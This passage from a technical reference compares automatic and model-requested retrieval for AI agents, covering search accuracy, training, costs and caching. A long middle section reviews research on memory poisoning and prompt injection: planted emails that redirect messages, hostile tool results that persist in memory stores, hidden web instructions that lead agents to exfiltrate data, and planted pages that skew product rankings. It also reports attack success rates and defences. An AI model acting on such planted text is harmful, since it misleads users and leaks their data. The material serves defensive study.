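Developers can require a search, forbid it or leave the choice to the model with settings like OpenAI's controls for tool calls. They can also prevent searching by leaving the search tool out of the request. Anthropic's web search tool also lets them set a maximum number of uses. Even when a search is required, the model writes the query, whereas the harness can run a search itself with the user's own words.

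*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared letting the model decide when to search with a harness that always searched. In experiments run in August 2026, four models answered 288 short questions about facts that had changed since their training, such as who now heads an organisation. In one condition, the model could use its provider's search tool up to twice. In the other, the harness sent each question to Google, had the same model summarise the titles and extracts of the top two results, and put the summary in the context.

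| Model | Share of questions it chose to search for | Right when the model decided | Right when the harness always searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

The harness scored 19 to 25 points higher, mostly for reasons other than always searching. The models skipped the search for only 6% to 12.5% of questions, so the decision to search can explain at most that many points. The rest must come from how the models searched or from the search engine, which also differed between the two conditions. Kale found that wrong answers after a search usually came from a badly worded query or a poor source.

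The questions also favoured the harness because they averaged fewer than nine words and were already good search queries. Amani and colleagues found that nearly 80% of real user prompts contained more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries that models wrote had fewer than 15. A harness that sent these long user prompts to a search engine unchanged would probably do much worse.

Kale compared search with no search on another 783 questions, about older facts that the models could have learned in training. Allowing search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 41.4% to 74.7%. When GPT-5 mini chose to search, it corrected 246 answers it had got wrong without search, but gave wrong answers to 26 questions it had got right. A rule of never searching for facts older than the training data would have lost most of these gains.

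*Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (Shakya, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) compared all three policies with the same search system, although on mathematics problems and with a fixed collection of documents instead of the web. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is now old. Adding text it hadn't requested lowered its accuracy in both tests. On 500 competition problems, it solved 44.2% with no retrieval, 42.4% when the harness searched once with the problem as the query and injected the results, and 50.6% when it could search for itself. On easier school problems, the figures were 82.1%, 75.8% and 83.2%.

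When the model decided whether to search, its entire improvement over the run without retrieval came from problems on which it did not search. It searched on 38.8% of the competition problems, where 25 answers changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. Shakya and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model can identify problems it can solve without searching. The different wording of the prompt may also have changed how the model reasoned, and they did not test the same prompt with the tool disabled.

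As with long histories, a model that can search again may recover when the first search misses. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) compared a fixed pipeline with an agent on the same 120 questions. The agent did much better than the pipeline on the 18 questions where it found the right document only in a later search. Searching again also led to errors. In one case, the agent needed the final total of a sum of money, but it changed its query to the total "allocated" and found a later, separate payment.

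A model that is forced to search may still not read the pages it finds. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied facts that had changed since the models were trained. They found that models often answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening the pages, and that these answers were more often out of date. A compulsory search also exposes the model to any hostile pages in the results, even when it didn't need to search.

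### Training models to search economically

Developers can also train a model to make better decisions about searching. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, show why rewarding only correct answers leads to over-searching. Searching sometimes helps and is never penalised, so within 50 training steps their model searched before almost every answer. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence.

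Penalizing every search by a fixed amount caused the opposite problem. The model stopped making searches it needed, its accuracy fell, and training collapsed after about 250 steps. A fixed penalty also doesn't adjust as the model changes. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between steps 100 and 300.

Tang and colleagues therefore have the model attempt each question several times with search and several times without, and set the penalty according to the results:

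$$R_{\text{search}} = \begin{cases} -\alpha N & \text{if it can answer without searching} \\ -\alpha \max(0,\, N - N_{\min}) & \text{if it succeeds only with search} \\ 0 & \text{if the attempts do not settle it} \end{cases}$$

Here *N* is the number of searches in an attempt, *N*<sub>min</sub> the smallest number in any successful attempt, and *α* the size of the penalty. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and only in a later stage of training, after the model has learned to search well. Without those conditions, a model could reduce its penalty by guessing.

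With Qwen2.5-7B, Tang and colleagues' method averaged 48.7% accuracy over seven question sets and used 0.97 searches per question. *HiPRAG* (2025), an earlier method in which a separate language model judges whether each search was necessary, averaged 49.8% but used 2.19 searches per question. With a 3B model, Tang and colleagues' method was more accurate than *HiPRAG* (45.8% against 43.6%) and used fewer searches.

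These methods have reduced over-searching much more than under-searching. HiPRAG cut needless searches from over 27% to 2.3%, but its lowest under-searching rate was still 29.0%. *Search Wisely* (2025), whose method rewards a model for searches it makes with confidence, reports a better balance but smaller changes, with 1.21% fewer needless searches and 7.33% fewer missed ones for a 3B model. These experiments all used small models and questions with known answers, so they did not test whether the models would learn to stop searching when a question has no answer.

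## Poisoned memories and web pages

Search results and stored memories can contain text that someone wrote to mislead an agent. The text may use prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a document or web page as an instruction, or it may simply state a falsehood. Either kind can interfere with the current task. It can do more damage if the agent saves it, because it then affects later sessions that don't use the original page. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

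*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives an example from office work. An attacker sends the user an email saying that a colleague has a new address. The user's assistant reads the email and saves the address. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

### Written, brought back and acted on

A poisoned memory does harm only if it gets through three stages. The agent or its harness must save it, something must put it into the context of a later session, and the model must act on it there. The chance of harm is the product of the three:

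$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{brought back} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{brought back})$$

The retrieval design determines the middle term. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each term separately. It has the same first author as PersistBench but is a different study. Its attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant, and cannot see the stored memories or the later conversation. The study tested 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or character, and in 200 it was about how an agent should act, such as where to send files.

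Most models saved most of the false memories. When the model wrote to memory through a tool, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the preference memories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For memories about an agent's actions, the range was wider, from 6.5% for Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4. The rates were mostly lower when a separate program read the conversation and chose what to save. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in a harness modelled on OpenAI's, and less in harnesses modelled on Anthropic's and Google's.

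Pulipaka and colleagues then started new sessions with 400 of these memories in the store. Half of the later requests were on a related subject. They compared three ways of choosing which memories the assistant would see. In the main version, a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, read the request and the whole store and picked the entries it judged useful. In another, the harness ran a similarity search over 40 to 60 memories and returned the closest 15 or 5. In the third, the harness put every memory in the context. The table shows how often the poisoned memory was retrieved, with the range across six models.

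| How the harness chose memories | Preferences, related request | Preferences, unrelated request | Agent actions, related request | Agent actions, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model picked them | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Similarity search, closest 15 | 97–99% | 34–44% | 100% | 99% |
| Similarity search, closest 5 | 90–92% | 3–6% | 100% | 98–99% |
| All memories in context | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

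For related requests, the choice of method made almost no difference. A false memory about where to send exported files is relevant to a request to export a file, so any method that looks for relevance will return it. For unrelated requests, the separate model kept out most of the poisoned memories, while similarity search kept them out only for preferences and with a short list.

The similarity figures for agent actions are probably too pessimistic. The other memories in the store came from Pulipaka's earlier work on personal facts, so a false rule about handling files may have been the only entry that resembled a work request. In a store full of real working notes, the false rule would compete with more entries like it.

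### From the context to the action

When a poisoned memory was in the context of a related agent task, the agent acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. (The paper's introduction calls this a retrieval rate, but its results show that it is how often the agent acted on the memory.) For preference memories, the range was 42% to 85%. On unrelated requests, agents acted on the poisoned memory in 6% to 17% of cases, and preference memories affected at most 6% of conversations. Models therefore ignored most poisoned memories that were unrelated to the request, much as they can ignore irrelevant harmless ones.

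On agent tasks with related requests, GPT-5.4 saved 81.0% of the poisoned memories, the selecting model returned 90.1% of those, and the agent acted on 86.3% of the memories returned. Multiplying these rates gives an overall attack success rate of 63%, compared with 68% when every memory was in the context. On unrelated requests, attacks succeeded 3% of the time with selection and 11% without it. Selecting memories therefore protects well against stray effects but poorly against an attacker who can guess what the user will ask for.

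Pulipaka and colleagues also estimate a figure of 21.6% for similarity search on the same unrelated requests. They assumed that agents act on a memory found by similarity as often as on one picked by the selecting model. For GPT-5.4, the rate for picked memories rests on 11 cases, all of which the selecting model had judged relevant enough to pick. Since the similarity search returned the poisoned memory every time, the true figure should be close to the 11% for having everything in context.

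The researchers also tested the real web versions of ChatGPT and Claude with 25 attacks that had already worked in their simulations. Each product saved the false memory in 24 cases. Real products can therefore save poisoned memories, but this result is little evidence of how often an arbitrary attack would succeed, and the test covered only the first stage.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks poisoned memories over longer periods. The benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and team chat, with each task in a separate session. The attacker adds hostile text to one tool result, normally in the first session. Before each later session, the harness retrieves memories and puts them in front of the request, so the benchmark tests only automatic injection. The table shows results for five memory systems on the 93 sequences that stay within one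 kind of work. "Returned" is the share of later tasks in which at least part of the hostile text came back, and "followed" is the share in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | GPT-5.6-Luna: returned | GPT-5.6-Luna: followed | GLM-5.3-Flash: returned | GLM-5.3-Flash: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 93% | 44% | 91% | 34% |
| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 31% | 9% | 19% | 2% |
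| Letta (a block that is always visible, plus search) | 72% | 46% | 100% | 15% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 72% | 21% | 75% | 7% |
| Memora (facts linked to past sessions) | 93% | 30% | 96% | 32% |

In Letta, how often the hostile text came back was only loosely related to how often the agent followed it. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the text came back in every later task and the agent followed it in 15% of them. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it came back less often, but the agent followed it three times as often. Part of this difference comes from the test design, because Yang and colleagues tuned the hostile text against GPT-5.6-Luna and reused it on the other models. They also counted a return when only a fragment of the text came back, and a fragment may no longer contain the instruction.

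Graphiti had the lowest return rate because it gives the agent only short facts about how people and things are related, not because it detects attacks. It still stores each session whole. In one banking task, the store held the hostile text word for word, but the retrieved facts left it out. Returning only short facts can also drop useful information. Earlier, Chen and colleagues found that a graph memory had lost most of the answers in agents' logs.

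A poisoned memory also persists in Letta's standing context, because the harness always shows that block and newer entries don't push the hostile text out. In sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed the four kinds of work, the other systems returned the poison less often over time, as newer entries competed with it. Letta kept returning it in more than half of later tasks, even more than 30 sessions on, and agents followed it at a steady rate of about 15%.

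Poisoning is less effective, however, when the memory already holds ordinary conversations. When Yang and colleagues stored about 50 of them before the attack, Letta returned the poison in 8% of later tasks, and the agent never followed it. The effect weakened in the other four systems but did not disappear. With Memora, agents followed the poison in only 5% of later tasks, but they followed it at least once in 45% of the task sequences. Tests on an empty memory therefore overstate how often agents follow poison, but even a low rate per task can let an attacker eventually succeed.

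Poisoned memories can also be copied. When an agent follows a hostile instruction, the harness may save a record of what the agent did as a new memory. In about half of the tasks where A-MEM or Letta returned the tuned poison to GPT-5.6-Luna, the context held both the original entry and later copies. Deleting the attacker's original entry may therefore not be enough to clean the store.

### Memory loaded at the start and memory on request

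None of these experiments let the model decide whether to look in its memory. In the nearest comparison, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw, with 3,240 test cases. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw, in the version they describe, reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

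HERMES saved the hostile content in 66.7% of cases on average and OpenClaw in 34.3%. Once saved, the content affected a later session in 64.7% of cases with HERMES and 17.4% with OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in later effects partly to automatic loading, which gives the model the hostile content without the model requesting it.

Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison is not controlled. The two agents have different instructions about what to save, so their stored entries differ in wording as well as number. Pulipaka and colleagues, who also used OpenClaw, describe it as always loading every memory, so its behaviour seems to depend on the version or settings. A low rate of harm is also ambiguous when the model has to request memories, because OpenClaw may have searched its memory and rejected the poison, or it may not have searched at all. As with leakage,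 a fair test would use the same store and model for both designs and count the useful memories missed.

Torres and colleagues tested a wider range of memory systems, though again only with automatic retrieval. They sent hostile emails and calendar invitations to five agents with four different models. The agents saved about 98% of them and acted on about 60%. ExpeL, which stores its own past attempts as worked examples, was the least likely to act on them, at 28% to 63%. Torres and colleagues suggest that models treat examples as less authoritative than stated facts.

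### Hostile pages in search results

A web page can do harm as soon as an agent reads it, while a memory can be poisoned only if the agent reads something hostile and saves it. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a software developer who used code from ChatGPT that came from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

Search results include bad pages even without an attack. Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% of 8,933 top-ranked search results came from content farms or similar sites. They also asked a small model 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search. Search changed 46 answers, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

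Their main experiment compared a harness that always searches with models that choose whether to search. For each of 300 questions, they wrote one unreliable page and added it to the real results of the first search. Some pages contained hidden instructions, and others contained misinformation, advertising, biased claims or harmful advice. The always-search harness sent the user's question to the search engine and put the results in the model's context. In the second design, the model could search up to three times. The third design was a research agent that broke the question into parts and checked its own progress.

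GPT-4.1-mini gave an unsafe answer to 90.5% of the questions when the harness always searched, 77.8% when the model chose its own searches, and 57.4% when it worked as a research agent. These rates are high because Dong and colleagues kept only questions on which their page had misled a small model. The choice of model mattered more than the design, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.6% when choosing its own searches, the lowest rate of any combination in the study.

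The number of searches explains much of the gap between designs. When GPT-4.1-mini decided when to stop, its unsafe rate stayed at about 74% whether the limit was three, six or nine searches. When Dong and colleagues made it use every search allowed, the rate fell to 49.9% with three searches and 36.7% with nine. With the number of searches fixed, the plain tool-calling agent was safer than the research agent. So the models that searched for themselves were safer mainly when they read more pages, and GPT-4.1-mini tended to stop too early.

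This benefit depends on the later results being clean, as they always were in SafeSearch. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports work in which the attacker placed an entry in the results of every search. The attack's success rate rose considerably because each new search seemed to confirm the last. Comparing one source with others therefore protects an agent only if the attacker did not write the other sources too.

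*Architecture Matters* (2026) made a similar comparison with a fixed collection of documents, some of them poisoned. Attacks succeeded 83.0% of the time against a pipeline that always retrieved once, and 45.9% of the time against an agent that controlled its retrieval. The attack success rates for two other designs were 27.0% and 51.9%. On the clean collection, the pipeline and the agent were almost equally accurate, at 92.0% and 92.4%, so the agent's greater resistance did not come with lower accuracy.

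This comes closest to a controlled comparison of automatic and model-requested retrieval under attack, since the questions and documents were the same. Like the comparisons on long histories, it does not isolate the effect of whether the system or the model starts the search. For stored memories, no comparison is as well controlled.

### Exposure and trust

Letting the model choose when to search reduces its exposure to hostile pages only if it often chooses not to search. For a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran searches on most of the real user prompts in Amani and colleagues' test, the reduction would be small.

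A model that writes its own queries can also find hostile pages that a harness searching only for the user's own words would not reach. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota et al., 2026) studies agents that rank products, jobs and flats. In one attack, a seller invents an ingredient and truthfully states that its product does not contain it. An agent that does not recognise the name may search for it and find planted pages that link the ingredient to illness. The agent then ranks competing products lower because their descriptions do not rule the ingredient out.

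Each company's stronger model searched for such names more often than its weaker one. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so frequently, and the planted text also changed their rankings in most of the four product categories. Davidson and colleagues simulated the search results instead of planting pages on the web, so the experiment does not show how easily a seller could get such a page into real results. It might not be hard, since no other pages about an invented word would compete with it.

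The same study supports the concern that automatic injection can lend text unearned trust. Davidson and colleagues placed the planted text after the product list, either in a user message or as a tool result, and it usually had more effect in the user message. For GPT-5.4 and the Grok models, the tool result had little or no benefit for the seller, which fits with models being trained to give tool output less authority. A harness that pastes retrieved pages into the user's message loses this protection. HERMES goes further by putting saved memories in the system prompt.

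Text in a user message also had more effect when it came before the product list than after it. Injected memories and documents often come first in the context, so their position may add to their influence.

Planted text can still influence a model that requested it. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their rankings even when the planted text arrived as a tool result, and many of SafeSearch's unsafe answers came from pages the model had requested. A model with a search tool can also leak information. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes a demonstration in which hidden instructions on a website made an agent retrieve confidential company data and send it to the attacker. The survey adds that search queries alone can reveal what a user is working on, and that more capable agents tend to include more private details in them.

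### Checks before saving

The easiest defence is to save less. Dash and colleagues could poison OpenClaw half as often as they could poison HERMES, mainly because OpenClaw has stricter rules about what to keep. The harness can also check each candidate memory before storing it.

Torres and colleagues built such a check. A language model scores each candidate memory on seven points, such as whether it could redirect messages, whether it contains an instruction and how trustworthy its source is. A fixed formula turns the scores into a decision, and a second model looks for signs that the text manipulated the first. With three of their four models, the check let through an average of 15% of hostile messages. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that struggled with the format, it let through 77%. They then added a second check on each memory when the harness retrieves it. Together, the two checks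 cut the share of successful attacks to less than 12% on average with the three stronger models, and to 20% with Llama.

The defence reduced usefulness only slightly on a simulated work week. The test's main weakness is that the attackers did not know about the defence. The scoring also gives a message from an internal contact almost as much trust as one from the user, so an attacker who takes over a colleague's account would start with an advantage.

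General-purpose detectors of prompt injection are a poor substitute. Dash and colleagues tested four on poisoned content. The best, a 70-billion-parameter model used as a guard, caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands or patterns, but only 43% of those written as ordinary facts or records. Torres and colleagues found a similar gap with a detector running on GPT-5.4-mini, which caught 85% of blunt instructions but only 6% of polite requests and false statements. An email about a colleague's new address contains nothing suspicious, so the harness can judge it only by knowing who sent it and what that person is allowed to change.

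### Labels and separation

A label can show where a memory came from, if the harness keeps the label. Memory systems often rewrite what they save, so a sentence from a stranger's web page can be stored as a plain statement about the user. Dash and colleagues recommend recording each entry's source so that the harness can hold back entries from untrusted sources during retrieval. Saha's harness already labels its notes as written by an AI session, but that experiment did not test the label against an attack.

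Separation means marking untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's words. Pulipaka and colleagues tested separation and written warnings in the setup where the model saves its own memories. The table shows the share of false preference memories that four of the models saved.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% | 64.2% | 95.0% |
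| A short warning in the system prompt | 96.8% | 94.6% | 21.0% | 86.6% |
| A longer warning, refined by automatic testing | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| The same longer warning, against an attacker who has adapted to it | 2.6% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Markers around outside text, with a reminder | 69.6% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

The longer warning nearly stopped the original attack on all four models, and the models still saved memories when users asked them to. When an attacker adapted to the warning, Kimi K2.6 again saved almost two-thirds of the false memories. Markers worked well for GPT-5.5 but badly for GPT-5.4, from the same company. A developer can't assume that either defence will still work after a change of model, and testing a defence against only one version of an attack makes the test too easy.

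Warnings were less effective for web pages. In SafeSearch, telling the model that some websites might be unreliable had little effect. Having GPT-4.1-mini filter the results first roughly halved the rate of unsafe answers, although the filter caught only 44.2% of the bad pages. The same model could often recognise a bad page when that was its only task, but it still used such pages when answering questions.

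### Asking the user

A harness could also ask the user before saving anything from an outside source, though none of these studies tested a confirmation step that the harness enforces. GPT-5.5 saved 94.6% of the false memories even with the short warning in the table, which prohibited updating memory from outside content unless the user confirmed it. A check in the program itself would not depend on the model following a written rule.

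Attackers can also exploit confirmation. One of Dash and colleagues' attacks took effect when the user said an ordinary "yes" during the conversation, which it used as permission to save. It worked in 67.9% of cases on OpenClaw and 76.0% on HERMES. A useful confirmation would therefore have to show the exact text and its source, and users would have to read it. Even then, a user with no reason to doubt the email might approve a false address for a colleague.

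### Measuring whether a defence works

Most of these results count the attacks that succeed, which can make a defence look better than it is. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without each defence. Some defences blocked attacks but introduced new wrong answers, and the ranking of the defences changed with the measure. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) gave 13 models manipulated search results and found that some answers moved towards the planted claims even when the test scored the attack as a failure.

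## Cost, delay and a rule for choosing

Injecting less text reduces both an agent's exposure to poisoned content and the developer's bill. The harness resends the whole context on each model call, so the developer pays for injected text every time. Text that the model must request costs almost nothing until the model requests it, but each request can add a model call and a delay.

### The price of text in every call

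At about four characters per token, Vercel's 8 KB index is roughly 2,000 tokens. An agent that makes 80 calls in a session reads it 80 times, or 160,000 input tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's ordinary price of $4 per million tokens, that costs $0.64.

Few developers pay that much, because providers offer prompt caching. When a model processes a prompt, it computes internal values for each token. The provider can save those values, and if a later request begins with exactly the same text, it reuses them and charges a fraction of the usual price. Text being saved usually costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price. This table uses the December 2026 prices in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and assumes that the provider saves the index on the first call and reuses it on the other 79.

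| Model | Cached price as a share of the input price | 160,000 cached tokens cost as much as | 80 calls without caching | 80 calls with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.5% | 4,000 full-price tokens | $1.28 | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5% | 8,000 | $0.64 | $0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5% | 8,000 | $0.32 | $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 16,000 | $0.48 | $0.05 |

OpenAI also charges 5% of the normal input price for cached text on its GPT-6.2 models and 10% on most other models from GPT-5.6 on. In its example at the 10% rate, processing the same opening text in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without caching.

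By default, Anthropic keeps saved values for five minutes after their last use and OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes, so a user who returns after lunch usually pays to save the context again. Cached text also takes up as much of the context as uncached text. Nor does caching affect the extra work that injected instructions can cause, and that work explains much of the 20% cost increase that Gloaguen and colleagues measured for context files.

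Requesting the index instead would not save much in a session that needs it. Suppose the model asks for it on call 20, when the context holds 50,000 tokens. On Opus 5.5, the extra call costs about $0.012 for rereading the context and writing a 100-token request. Keeping the index in the conversation for the remaining 60 calls costs about $0.034 more. The total is $0.046, slightly more than the $0.042 for injecting the index from the start. There is no cost in a session that never needs the index, so requesting is cheaper on average unless more than about nine in ten sessions need it, though the difference is at most a few cents per session.

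### Where changing text goes

The provider can reuse saved values only for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, because the model computes each token's values from that token and everything before it. The model must recompute everything from the first changed word onward, so a change near the start leaves less to reuse than a change near the end.

A small block of changing text early in the prompt can cost far more than a large block that stays the same, because the text after it has to be reprocessed. Suppose a harness refreshes a 500-token block of memories in the system prompt before each call, and 50,000 tokens of conversation follow. On Opus 5.5, reprocessing the conversation costs $0.20 per call at the ordinary price, compared with $0.01 from the cache. Adding the block at the end instead would keep the conversation in the cache and cost about $0.002.

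Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured the effect with agents that answered research questions by searching the web. Each agent had a 10,000-token system prompt. In one condition, a unique string at the start of the prompt prevented any reuse, as a timestamp would. Moving the string to the end of the system prompt cut the cost of a session by 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46% for GPT-4o, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.2. The wait for the first word of a reply fell by 6% to 31%.

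Lumer and colleagues advise against caching tool results, because caching the whole context made GPT-4o 8.8% slower to start replying. OpenAI recommends keeping the history of a long conversation unchanged so that later calls can reuse it. The advice probably differs because the system prompt accounted for most of the cost in Lumer and colleagues' sessions, while most of the context in a long coding session is history.

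The three kinds of automatic injection have different costs. Standing context is cheap as long as it stays the same. Claude Code protects the cache by not re-reading CLAUDE.md at each turn. Trigger-based injection can add text at the end of the conversation, which keeps everything before it in the cache. According to Anthropic, skills and notices about changed files arrive this way. Similarity retrieval is riskier because it may select different text for each request. A harness that pastes the results into the system prompt loses the cache on nearly every turn.

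Compaction also discards the cached conversation, although the next call has a much shorter history to process. Willison (2026) quotes a Claude Code developer as saying that the team builds its whole harness around prompt caching and treats a low rate of cache reuse as an incident.

A harness that puts changing text last can still fail to reuse its saved prompt. Anthropic's interface lets developers mark where the saved part of a prompt ends. If that mark comes after a timestamp, the developer pays the higher price for saving on every request and never reuses the saved text. Layout also matters when the model searches for itself. Chen and colleagues put AutoMEM's fixed instructions first and the question last, which raised the share of input AutoMEM could reuse from 5.4% to over 50%.

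Some memory systems also use many tokens to build an index before anyone asks a question. On records of agents' work, HippoRAG had to answer about 32 questions about the same record before its average token use per question, including indexing, fell below that of DCI-Lite, which needs no index. LightMem, which builds a lighter index, had to answer about two.

### Measured delays

A search that the harness runs before calling the model usually takes well under a second. In *AutoRAGBench* (2026), a plain keyword search took 0.10 seconds per question. Retrieval pipelines that language models designed took 0.50 to 2.01 seconds, including any model calls to rewrite the question or re-rank the results. The slowest pipeline scored lower than several faster ones.

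Without searching, the model may have to read a very long context, which is also slow. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) timed two memory systems at 0.78 and 1.18 seconds per question, including the answer, compared with 1.73 seconds when the model read the full conversation. With longer histories, *Agent Memory: Characterization and System Implications of Stateful Long-Horizon Workloads* (2026) measured about 38 seconds for reading everything and under 0.1 seconds for Mem0. The Mem0 figure probably covers only the lookup, since it is too short to include a model writing an answer. In tasks that ran over several sessions, however, *MemoryArena* (2026) found that agents with the full history in context were fastest and agents with external memory were slowest, probably because the latter used their memory repeatedly.

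Model-requested retrieval takes longer than automatic retrieval mainly because the model has to write. *LatentRAG* (Zheng and Worring, 2026) compared one automatic search with Search-R1, an agent trained to search in several steps. On questions that needed several facts, the agent took 16 to 22 times as long, and it spent about 90% of that time writing its reasoning and queries. The searches themselves were quick, and commercial web search is similarly quick. Parallel (2026), which sells a search service, quotes independent measurements in which five services, including its own, averaged between 0.33 and 1.72 seconds per search.

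Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, found a smaller gap between an agent and a more elaborate fixed pipeline. The agent took 1.5 times as long on average and used 3.3 times as many input tokens. On questions about finance, it took 10.2 seconds instead of 9.0 with GPT-4.1-nano, and 93.8 seconds instead of 62.6 with Qwen3-32B. The pipeline had a language model rewrite every question before searching, which took almost half its time, so plain injection would probably have beaten the agent by a much larger margin. The agent also never took more than three turns.

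Search can make a model write more or less. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found that on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, models wrote about 4,100 tokens per task without search and between 1,600 and 2,900 with it. On its test of factual knowledge, search roughly doubled or tripled how much they wrote. A model may reason at length about a question it cannot answer, and a search can cut that short. Xie and colleagues' Tokens Per Correctness combines token use with accuracy, but it scores one design at a time and does not identify which text to inject.

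### A rule for one piece of text

The four outcomes in the allergy table at the start lead to a simple rule for deciding whether to put a piece of text in every context or make it available only through a tool. The rule is original to this reference, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

If the harness injects the text, the user gains the benefit *V* whenever the answer needs it, which happens with probability *p*. The rest of the time, the text does harm *h*. If the model has to request the text, it does so with probability *r* when the answer needs it and *q* when it does not. The expected results, before costs, are:

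$$\text{inject: } pV - (1-p)h \qquad\qquad \text{on request: } p\,rV - (1-p)\,q\,h$$

Let *D* be the extra cost of injecting, in money and delay, after subtracting what the requests would have cost. Injecting is better when the difference between the two results exceeds *D*:

$$p(1-r)V > (1-p)(1-q)h + D$$

The left side is the benefit lost when the model fails to ask. The right side is the harm that injection does to answers that do not need the text, plus the extra cost of injection. A request that does not return the text should not count towards *r*.

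The table applies the rule to a nut allergy and to a preference for short paragraphs. The common unit for *V*, *h* and *D* is the benefit of following the short-paragraph preference once. The values are illustrative guesses. The allergy's *r* is close to the 11% of InMind tasks in which A-RAG's searches found the needed fact.

| | Nut allergy | Style preference |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance the answer needs the text | 0.02 | 0.05 |
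| *r*, chance the model asks when it needs the text | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| *q*, chance it asks when it does not | 0 | 0 |
| *V*, benefit when needed | 100 | 1 |
| *h*, harm when not needed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *D*, extra cost of injecting | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Left side | 0.02 × 0.9 × 100 = 1.8 | 0.05 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.02 |
| Right side | 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.296 | 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.29 |
| Better design | Inject | On request |

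The allergy result does not depend much on the exact guesses. With the other values fixed, injecting stays better until *V* falls below about 16, or until fewer than about one conversation in 300 needs the fact. The style preference would belong in every context only if more than half of the conversations needed it. Some preferences apply that often, such as the language a user wants answers in.

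Carrying a 30-token fact through a ten-call conversation on Opus 5.5 costs about two hundredths of a cent, so the monetary part of *D* is tiny for short facts. For most personal facts, the decision therefore depends on *h*, the harm done to unrelated answers. Price matters more for long documents and for text that invalidates the cache.

### Adding a filter

A similarity search injects text only when it seems relevant. Let *s* be the chance that the filter lets the text through when the answer needs it, and *f* the chance that it does so when the answer does not. The rule becomes:

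$$p(s-r)V > (1-p)(f-q)h + D$$

With *s* = *f* = 1, this is the original rule. A filter reduces the harm by lowering *f*, but is worth having for a high-stakes fact only if *s* is well above *r*. In InMind, plain embedding search with the larger embedding model found the needed fact in 6.4% of tasks. With *s* = 0.064 and *r* = 0.1, the left side for the allergy is negative, so the filter does worse than leaving the model to search.

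A better filter could compete with standing context. Jetriever ranked the needed exchange first in about 85% of InMind tasks. Suppose a filter with *s* = 0.85 also added the allergy to a tenth of unrelated conversations, at the same *D*. The left side of the rule would be 1.5 and the right side about 0.12, a lead of 1.38 over leaving the text available on request. Standing context would still be slightly better, with a lead of 1.50, unless *h* were above about 0.34.

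An index works differently, because it raises *r* while adding little text of its own.

### The effect of better models

If a better model requests text more reliably, *r* rises and the case for injecting the text weakens. For the allergy, on-request retrieval is better once *r* exceeds about 0.85. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 already opened the relevant skill on about 97% of Han and colleagues' tasks in Claude Code. That result may not carry over to looking up an allergy before writing a macaron recipe, because the context includes a skill's description from the start but nothing about the allergy until the model requests it.

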